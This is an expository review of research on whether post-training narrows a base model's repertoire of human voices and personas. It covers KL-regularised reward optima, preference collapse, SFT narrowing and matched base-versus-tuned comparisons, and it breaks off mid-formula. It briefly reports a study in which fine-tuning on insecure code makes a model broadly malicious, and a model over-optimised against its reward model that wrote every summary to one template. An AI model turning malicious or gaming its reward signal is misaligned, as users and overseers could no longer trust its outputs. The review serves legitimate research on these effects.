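# Does post-training erode a base model's range of human characters?

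## Base models, post-training and what it would mean to lose a character

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the network predicts well what comes next in an enormous collection of books, news, code and forum posts. The result is a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and carries out tasks. The chatbots that the public uses have gone through both phases.

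A base model can write like many kinds of people because many kinds of people wrote its training text. Several research groups suspect that post-training narrows this range. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the linguists Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) set out to test their subjective impression that post-training leaves a base model "flattened" and no longer able to simulate people unlike the helpful assistant. This is hard to test partly because a model can lose a voice in several different ways, and a test for one can miss the others.

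### How next-word prediction produces many voices

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a language model generates text. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. This procedure doesn't specify a speaker, but good predictions depend on who is speaking.

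A text might begin, "The council voted last night to close the library on Saturdays." Under a newspaper's masthead, a likely continuation is "Councillors approved the measure by seven votes to four, citing a shortfall in the leisure budget." Under a username on a town forum, it might be "so thats the one day my kids can actually go. brilliant. who do i email". To predict both, a model has to infer from the surrounding text what sort of person is writing, including what they care about and whether they use apostrophes. A wrong guess about the author makes every later word harder to predict, so training pushes the model to guess correctly.

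A character is a pattern of voice, beliefs and dispositions that a model can write as. Most papers use the term "persona". A model's repertoire is the set of characters it can produce under some prompt, and how faithfully it produces each. Even a base model's repertoire has gaps. Milička and colleagues give the example of an illiterate person, who leaves no writing for the model to learn from.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Write $c$ for the conversation so far, $u$ for the next utterance and $z$ for the hidden state of whoever is speaking (their emotions, beliefs and goals). Human dialogue then follows

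$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

One can read this as first drawing a speaker who fits the context, then drawing something that speaker would say. The more detailed the context, the fewer speakers fit it. A short list of demographic traits still leaves a wide range of speakers, since people who share an age, a job and a political party can differ enormously. The formula describes the human text, and a base model matches it only as well as its data and training allow.

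Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not chosen one. If the player regenerates its final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. On their account, the model likewise maintains a distribution over characters, and each turn of the conversation narrows it.

### The stages of post-training

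Even before post-training, a base model can serve as a crude assistant. A developer writes a transcript in which a helpful assistant answers questions, ends it with a new question, and lets the model continue. Post-training makes this behaviour reliable and removes the need for the transcript.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. As in pretraining, the optimiser raises the probability of the given text, but nearly all of the text now comes from one kind of speaker. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that if nothing restrains this objective, the best-scoring model gives the example answer a probability of one, even when many other replies would be reasonable.

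Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. A KL penalty penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model's probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model directly to the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Both methods lower the probability of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, so the result depends on the judges' tastes, which a single example answer does not reveal.

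In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or by running the model's code against tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to success. The score does not depend on voice, so a correct proof in the manner of a grumpy village schoolmaster receives the same reward as one in textbook prose. The model may still lose the ability to write as the schoolmaster, because training changes weights that every character shares.

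Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a complete example of post-training from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained their base model with SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, to make one version that reasons at length and another that answers directly. They also trained a version by applying RL directly to the base model, which lets researchers study the effects of RL without those of SFT and DPO. They released the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) between stages.

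### The persona selection model

Post-training makes the Assistant the default character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, written for the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, drawn from the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. They claim that post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users of a chatbot are mostly dealing with that character.

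They do not claim that this idea is original. The pseudonymous writer janus had set out much of the first claim in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which separates the simulator (the trained network) from the simulacra (the characters in its text). In it, janus argues that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, including conflicting ones, without having any of those goals itself. The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who likened GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Shanahan and colleagues concluded something similar in 2023: a base model has no authentic voice behind the roles.

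Marks and colleagues add that a training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example answer contains a security hole that nobody asked for, its writer is more likely to be careless or malicious than competent, and training on it shifts the Assistant in that direction on unrelated topics too. The strictest version of this view treats all fine-tuning as conditioning in the sense of probability theory, so that training only reweights the probabilities the model already assigns to possible speakers. The other characters would then all still be in the model, but they would be improbable. Marks and colleagues consider this version too strong, and they leave open how complete their own account is.

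Kang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think post-training removes the model's ability to take on a personality from context, so the personality part of $z$ hardly depends on $c$ any more. Both groups expect the Assistant to dominate when the prompt is neutral, but they disagree about what happens when the prompt calls for a different character.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest that a post-trained model asked to speak as, say, a conservative voter may produce the Assistant's impression of one. The portrayal would be simplified because it was filtered through a single character. They also offer a rival explanation, that post-training makes all output less random, regardless of character. Both explanations predict less varied text, so finding it would not be enough to tell them apart.

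### Default collapse, steerability loss and erasure

Dierking and colleagues define default collapse as the concentration of a model's answers on one view or voice when the prompt specifies no perspective. They define steerability loss as a decline in the model's ability to take on another view or voice when told to. Both come in degrees, and neither implies the other. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) drew a related distinction between matching the spread of opinion in a population and faithfully reflecting a perspective on request. Erasure goes further than either default collapse or steerability loss, because the ability to produce the character is gone from the weights and only new learning could restore it.

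A base model might be given a page of readers' letters about whether the state should pay farmers to leave field edges wild. Its continuations will sometimes include a sceptical farmer, along with a birdwatcher and a retired civil servant. If we ask a post-trained model the same question a hundred times, without the letters, and it returns a hundred courteous summaries of the benefits and drawbacks, it shows default collapse.

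A researcher can then tell the same model to answer as a farmer who has watched three such schemes come and go. It may write, "The first lot paid eleven months late. The second changed the rules after I'd sown. Now a lad with a tablet wants to measure my hedges." If it does so reliably, and holds the position under questioning, it can still play the farmer. The model then has the first kind of damage but not the other two, and adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to show this. Developers may well want a narrow default like this, provided the model drops it on request.

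A model with steerability loss, by contrast, might respond to the same instruction with "Well, I reckon there's good sense on both sides of the gate" and then give the usual courteous summary, changing its wording but not the opinions it expresses. Because a change in output alone proves little, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fidelity to the requested perspective as the criterion. To apply it here, a researcher would compare the model's answers with those of actual sceptical farmers.

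Dierking and colleagues also distinguish a model that can't express a perspective from one that can but doesn't when instructed. They show the model two answers and ask which one expresses the perspective. If the model picks out the farmer's answer but doesn't give it when told to speak for him, it is failing to follow the instruction. If it can't pick out the answer, the problem goes beyond following instructions, though the farmer may still be represented in the weights.

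Behaviour alone cannot show that a model has lost a character. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes the same point about machine unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget part of its training data. A model that no longer produces a fact may have lost it or may only be suppressing it. Researchers in that field try to tell the two apart by retraining the model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a test from earlier work by Deeb and Roger, which briefly trains the model on text about the forgotten subject that leaves out the answers to the test questions. If the answers come back anyway, the model still held the information. For the farmer, one could train the model on his letters about milk prices and tractor repairs, then ask it about field edges. If his particular grievances returned, that would count as re-elicitation, the recovery of a character that the weights still hold. A capable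 model might work out his views from the letters, so the test needs a comparison model that never had the character.

Relearning speed provides such a comparison. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned a set of artificial rules and were then fine-tuned on data without some of them. After moderate fine-tuning, the networks relearned most of the missing rules much faster than a fresh network learned them. After long fine-tuning, that advantage disappeared. Suppression and erasure may therefore be early and late stages of one process, at least for artificial rules, which are less complex than human characters. A fresh network learned the simplest rules within a few steps, while the fine-tuned one took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning alone is therefore weak evidence of erasure.

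In the formula, default collapse concentrates $p(z \mid c)$ on the Assistant when $c$ is vague. Steerability loss, in its simplest form, keeps $p(z \mid c)$ concentrated on the Assistant even when $c$ specifies the farmer. Erasure destroys the farmer's own $p(u \mid c, z)$, which no choice of context can make up for.

### Two limits on the base model as a baseline

Most of the evidence comes from giving the same task to a base model and to the post-trained model made from it. Frontier laboratories seldom release their base models, so Grief-Albert and colleagues, whose pairs run from 7 to 32 billion parameters (weights), say they cannot tell whether their findings hold at frontier scale. Some developers of open-weight models, whose post-trained weights anyone can download, also withhold the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 has no released base model.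 Researchers also cannot run most tests for erasure on closed models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed published research and found that people studying closed models did almost nothing but prompt them, while most studies that retrained a model or examined its internals needed the weights (CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*). Marks and colleagues print a story continued by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's staff can sample from but outsiders cannot.

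The other limit is that recent "base" models were trained on a good deal of chatbot text, some of it by accident. Milička and colleagues write that nobody can rule out that base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. They compare davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic testing could contaminate it. Marks and colleagues write that descriptions of earlier chatbots enter the training text of later ones and appear to influence the characters those models enact.

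Developers also include such text on purpose. Many now add a stage called mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve skills such as mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions with answers and model-written reasoning in their mixture to prepare the model for post-training. In a trial that held the total amount of text constant, the mixture with this material scored higher than the one without it on every group of base-model benchmarks, including mathematics, where the score was 48.7 rather than 43.1. Such gains make the practice likely to spread, though there are exceptions. According to a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 excluded synthetic data and other models' output.

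A matched pair built on such a base measures only the change after the base checkpoint. If mid-training had already moved the model towards the Assistant, the comparison misses that part of the shift, so a small difference between the two models doesn't necessarily mean that the human range survived.

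## Why training for reward concentrates a model on few kinds of answer

RLHF and DPO have the same objective, and a short formula describes the model that would maximise it. We can use this formula to work out how perfect training would affect a voice that raters like slightly less than another.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer to it. The base model gives the answer a probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and the reward model gives it a score $r(x,y)$. Training searches for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

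$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the trained model's own answers, so it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The parameter $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Many papers multiply the penalty by $\beta$ instead, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of this one, and 0.1 in such a paper is 10 here. In practice, the reference model is often the model after SFT instead of the base model, in which case the formula describes only the changes made after SFT.

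The maximum, which Dierking and colleagues take over from earlier work, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. A rearrangement shows why no other model does better. The objective equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

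Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers to some question are blunt and 70% are courteous, and that every blunt answer gets a reward 0.1 lower than every courteous one. The formula multiplies the odds of bluntness by $e^{-0.1\beta}$. At $\beta = 10$ that factor is 0.37, and the blunt share falls to about 14%. The share falls to about one answer in 350 at $\beta = 50$ and one in 51,000 at $\beta = 100$.

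A reward gap of 0.1 means that raters are almost evenly split. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward difference $d$ means that a rater picks the higher-reward answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. For $d = 0.1$ that is 52.5%, yet the resulting model would almost never be blunt. These values of $\beta$ are not unusual: *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the typical range at 10 to 100 in the convention used here. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often. At $\beta = 10$, the optimal model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

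Still, the blunt voice never completely disappears while $\beta$ is finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the base model does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the usual name for concentration on a few outputs. The guarantee is weak, because at $\beta = 50$ a model that dropped the blunt voice would score only about 0.00006 below the optimum, less than a thousandth of the reward gap between the voices. Since training is noisy, a difference that small would hardly affect the result.

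### Familiarity as a tie-breaker

The blunt voice lost because raters slightly disliked it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling*, better known for the prompting method in its title, that a model narrows even when all the answers are equally good. People tend to like text that feels familiar and reads easily, and the paper uses the base model's own probabilities as a stand-in for familiarity. The reward then has two parts,

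$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. Put this into the optimum, and the familiarity term becomes $e^{\alpha\beta \log \pi_{\text{base}}} = \pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha\beta}$, which merges with the base probability already there:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

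Among answers of equal true quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to the power $1+\alpha\beta$ and rescaled. With $\alpha\beta = 1$, every probability is squared before rescaling, so the most common of three equally good answers rises from 50% to about 66%, while the other two fall from 30% and 20% to about 24% and 11%.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, though a familiar answer may also be clearer, which is a good reason to prefer it. The size of the effect is less certain, because the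 estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the bias depends on the average, the exponent for a 200-token answer is roughly $1+\alpha\beta/200$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 10$, that is 1.03, which would hardly change the shares.

### Preference collapse

A better reward model would not prevent this concentration. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward with no KL penalty puts all the probability on the best-scoring answer, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that if 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, the optimal model without the penalty gives that answer every time.

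Xiao and colleagues then add the KL penalty and find a different bias. With two possible answers and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives each answer in proportion to the base model's probability of giving it times the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, but the base model gives it only 20% of the time. The trained model then gives it 27% of the time. It would match the raters' split only if the base model gave both answers equally often. When the base model's probability of giving an answer is practically zero, raters cannot raise it, and a minority preference can vanish, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

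They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect answer length, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. This makes the result less worrying for characters, because a voice's share of the probability is a sum over a great many answers and can be moderate even when any two particular answers have very different probabilities.

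Papers disagree about which term causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and says the penalty counteracts it. They differ because they compare the penalty with different alternatives. A KL penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, but less than a rule that gives each answer the share of raters who prefer it, because at $\beta = 10$ the penalty raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

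A simple bonus for variety cannot replace the base model in the training objective, because it does not separate natural answers from unnatural ones. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the base model and rewarded variety directly, OPT-1.3B wrote text that hardly read as language, and they had to bring the base model back to identify which answers were natural.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more likely one answer is than another at the optimum. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 1000$, a setting the paper describes as common, the better answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The worse answer still has a nonzero probability, but in practice the model will never produce it.

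When two answers earn equal rewards, however, the exponential factors cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usually the case in RL with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. A correct proof in a rare voice therefore stays as rare among correct proofs as it was in the base model.

Actual training can narrow a model further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not change. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured. This is likely because training strengthens only the answers that are sampled, so an early lead grows. The model was capable of producing a mixture. When the researchers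 raised the reward for the correct answer that was less probable under the base model, many runs learned to give both about equally often.

### Narrowing without a reward

SFT can narrow a model just as much, even though it has no reward to maximise. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the example answers. If the examples all come from one kind of writer, the best-fitting model writes like that writer. In an early measurement, *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) compared 32 answers to each of 100 questions from the same model before and after ordinary SFT and found less variety afterwards.

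The same logic implies that SFT on varied data should widen a model that is too narrow. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

The inverse of the collision probability is an effective number of choices. The shares of 50%, 30% and 20% from the typicality example count as 2.6 choices. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to sum to 100% lowers this to 2.0. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of the data $p$ and the model $q$ differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. So as SFT brings the model closer to its data, the model's variety must approach the data's, whether it started higher or lower.

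In one experiment, four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on human answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median collision probabilities (the chance that two sampled answers are the same) 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started above the human level and others below, and fine-tuning on human solutions again moved them towards it. However, a model could spread its answers as widely as the public does and still attribute opinions to the wrong people.

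Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The developers then trained this narrowed model on a broader collection, written by several models, to make the version that answers directly. That version had lost only 38% of the base model's diversity. This comparison isn't a clean test of whether having few sources reduces diversity, because the broader collection also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning. The versions trained by RL directly on the base model, with no SFT, kept 93% of its diversity. The largest losses here therefore came from imitating other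 models' answers, not from training for reward.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, $e^{\beta r}$ as the likelihood, and the trained model as the posterior. On this view, reward training updates the base model on evidence about which answers are wanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty keeps the update modest, while a weak one makes the evidence count as almost certain.

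We can apply this to the mixture of speakers from the previous section, where the base model in effect draws a speaker $z$ and then something that speaker would say. Multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ changes each speaker's share in proportion to the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over that speaker's answers. Among each speaker's answers, those with higher reward also become more common. The sceptical farmer becomes rarer, and if raters dislike swearing, he also swears less. Even perfect conditioning can therefore make a character less faithful to the people it came from.

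It should not erase him, though. At $\beta = 50$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds against the farmer by about 148. If the penalty stays the same, a prompt that multiplies the odds in his favor by 148 restores his old share. The conditioning view therefore predicts that training suppresses characters, but that a context pointing strongly enough to any one of them can bring it back.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this well. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, but this does not happen if the same code appears in training as the answer to a user who explicitly asked for it. The model learns to produce the same text in both cases. The request changes what that text implies about its writer, since someone who inserts a security hole on request is just being helpful. If training only strengthened particular outputs, the request should have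 mattered much less.

The theory's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately, as if the model had a different table of probabilities for each one. Real training adjusts weights that all prompts share. Taken literally, the formula implies that training on neutral questions has no effect on a prompt that tells the model to speak as a farmer, because that prompt never came up in training. Dierking and colleagues found that the effects do spread. After they used neutral questions to train models towards one side of a disagreement, the models leaned the same way on topics left out of training and became worse at taking the other side when told to.

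A defender of the conditioning view could reply that if each example is evidence about who the Assistant is, it should affect every prompt the Assistant answers, and enough such evidence could outweigh an explicit instruction. That is reasonable, but it makes the view much harder to test. Unless someone can say in advance how much evidence an example carries, the view is compatible with almost any amount of spread across prompts. Dierking and colleagues found that a little further training restored much of the lost ability. This finding is more useful because we would expect it if the ability had been suppressed, but not if it had been erased.

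Training also departs from the formula in other ways. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to produce the ideal posterior with any setting of its weights, in which case training can only approximate it. The objective as a whole measures how close the model is to that posterior, and the KL penalty within it measures how far the model has moved from the base model, but both are computed only on the training prompts. A prompt about the farmer that never appears in training affects neither, so training could overwrite what the network has learned about him without penalty.

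Some developers train without a KL penalty, as in the RL stage for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Without the penalty, the result depends on the path training takes and when it stops, which the formula doesn't account for.

Two networks could therefore match the formula equally well on every training prompt even if only one can still voice the farmer's grievances. Because the formula doesn't distinguish between them, finding out whether a trained model has kept that ability requires testing the model itself.

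## Text written before and after post-training

The simplest way to test whether a model has lost a voice in post-training is to give the base model and the post-trained version the same prompts and compare what they write. People noticed a difference by reading samples before anyone measured it.

### The first reports

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. Text-davinci-002 answered the question "Are bugs real?" in almost the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer and that people must decide for themselves. It often gave a single token a probability above 99%, while davinci's continuations varied widely. When janus asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

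Raising the temperature did not make the model's replies more varied, which suggests that the model had not merely become less random. A higher temperature evens out the token probabilities before the program draws from them, and the usual value is 1. At 1.4 the stock reply hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before it departed from the stock reply. When janus altered a sentence in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the reply often ended with the same sentence as before, word for word. janus found no such fixed endings in davinci.

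But the effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python, text-davinci-002 spread its numbers more evenly than davinci did. So it could still vary its numbers but didn't when asked in the ordinary way, which is default collapse in the terms used here.

janus blamed RLHF. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction to the top of the post. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on answers that people had rated highly, which is a form of SFT. Other researchers tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. Over several prompts, they found no consistent tendency for the base model to be the most varied. They concluded that there was no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other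 fine-tuning. davinci was also the wrong model for the comparison, since OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from a different base, code-davinci-002.

This doesn't rule out that RLHF narrows a model's output. janus's corrected post still cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained too hard against its reward model wrote all its summaries to one template, including the misspelling "postponees". The post also mentions an RLHF model whose stories kept ending in wedding parties. The early measurements were mostly of how spread out the next-token probabilities were, and they can miss this kind of repetition because a model can have many likely options at every word and still end its stories the same way.

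*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) addresses characters more directly. It analyses 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and concludes that successive versions of GPT-3 became less and less able to write as different implied authors. In literary theory, the implied author is the person a text seems to come from, who may differ from both the real writer and the narrator. The trend suggests that post-training may narrow a model's range, but successive versions of a commercial model can differ in many other ways, as the mix-up over text-davinci-002 showed. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version removes most of that uncertainty.

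### Voice and style in matched pairs

One way to test whether a model can keep to an author's voice is to give it the first part of a text and compare its continuation with what the author wrote next. Milička and colleagues did this with 500-word passages from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English that covers many genres. The base models simply continued the text, but the post-trained models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers instructed them to continue "in the same manner and style". The test is more demanding than most in this section because the model must match a particular voice and is given a page of it.

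The researchers scored the texts on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One dimension runs from involved writing, which uses second-person pronouns and verbs such as "assume" and "believe", to dense informational writing. Another separates texts that rely on the reader knowing the situation ("over there", "yesterday") from texts that make everything explicit. Human authors' style also shifts as they write, so the researchers scaled each model's average shift by how much the two halves of the human texts varied.

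The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its shift was about as large as the drift between the two halves of a human text. davinci-002 also did well, especially on the situational dimension, where most other models failed. Most models made the writing more informational and explicit. The post-trained Llama failed completely on some passages, and its continuations of these scored nearly the same however much the originals differed. The researchers also compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, both with some post-training. News and academic prose changed little, while fiction changed a good deal.

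This is decent evidence that post-training makes a model worse at continuing in another person's voice. But the prompt accounts for some of the difference in style. With the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like newer OpenAI models than like itself with a short prompt. Anyone who compared models with such a prompt in place would attribute some of its effect to the weights.

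*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result by counting individual features. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models wrote 500-word continuations of human passages. Post-trained models used present participial clauses (as in "Smiling, she closed the door") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used the words "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. Llama's base models matched human text more closely. The 2025 journal version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* reports that the differences from human writing persist in larger models.

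Such habits make chatbots easy to spot, but they are a poor guide to how many characters a model can write. A novelist may overuse participles in every character's speech and still keep the characters distinct. Post-training also doesn't always add the habits that people associate with chatbots. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten by the post-trained version. The base model produced 28 pieces of markdown formatting and 4 em dashes, while the post-trained model produced 5 pieces of formatting and no em dashes. Ten essays from each version of one small model can't establish a trend, but they show that post-training can suppress a habit the base model already had.

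Base models don't imitate human writing perfectly either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes work by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, who found that text from base models differed from human news writing in grammar, vocabulary and other respects. It also describes a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues in which human writers differed more from one another than any of them did from the models, as if each model wrote like an average person. A model can therefore be fairly close to every writer and still have a much smaller range than the group.

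*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested range more directly by comparing the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models slightly favoured 7. The post-trained models favoured it strongly, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread by a standard statistical measure.

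The gap depended on how the researchers asked. When they requested ten numbers in one reply, three of the four post-trained 70B models used the eleven numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of this length most often contains three repeats. The base model's sequences also most often had three, while the post-trained models' most often had none. People asked to be random also favour 7 and avoid repeating themselves. By this measure the post-trained models behaved more like one typical person, so randomness is an awkward proxy for human variety.

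Their poetry contest is more relevant to voice. Three 70B models each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, and paid raters compared random pairs. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem rated most original but never the one rated most pleasant. One of its coffee poems ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while a post-trained model's includes "Warm and dark, a soothing friend". Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Preference training on judgements like these would favour pleasant poems.

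Counting only the winners probably helped the base model, because a model whose poems vary widely in quality has a better chance of producing an outlier. By overall preference, its poems typically ranked between tenth and eleventh out of fifteen. The contest shows that the base model could produce something unusual, but not that most of its poems were good.

Dialogue seems at first to give the opposite result. People tend to reuse the grammar of whoever has just spoken to them, so a model that had lost its sensitivity to other voices might do this less. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) measured this in eight matched pairs of base and post-trained Llama and Gemma models, using 707 everyday dialogues in which model-written replies replaced one speaker's turns. Parsing software broke every turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence can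 consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". In all eight pairs, the post-trained model reused more rules from the previous turn. The odds that a given rule would reappear were 1.56 times those for the base models.

However, the post-trained models' replies contained more grammatical structure, so they overlapped more with any turn, even one from an unrelated conversation. Once Eberstadt held the amount of structure in the reply constant, the post-trained models' odds of reuse were 0.60 times those of the base models. This adjustment is imperfect because post-training itself changed the amount of structure. Still, without the adjustment, the base models were closer to the human speakers. Four of the eight base models were statistically indistinguishable from people, while every post-trained model echoed the previous turn more than people did.

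### The Olmo 3 study, stage by stage

Most of these comparisons test a model only before and after post-training, so they can't show when the change happened. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3. These were the base model, six versions trained by RL alone (RL-Zero), and both the Think line, which reasons at length, and the Instruct line, which answers directly, after each of SFT, DPO and RL. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about values.

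To measure how much the answers differ in meaning, the researchers used a separate network that turns a text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Write $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between the vectors of answers $i$ and $j$, so that its cosine measures how similar they are. If the answers to a prompt form $N$ pairs, their semantic diversity is

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos\theta_{ij}\big),$$

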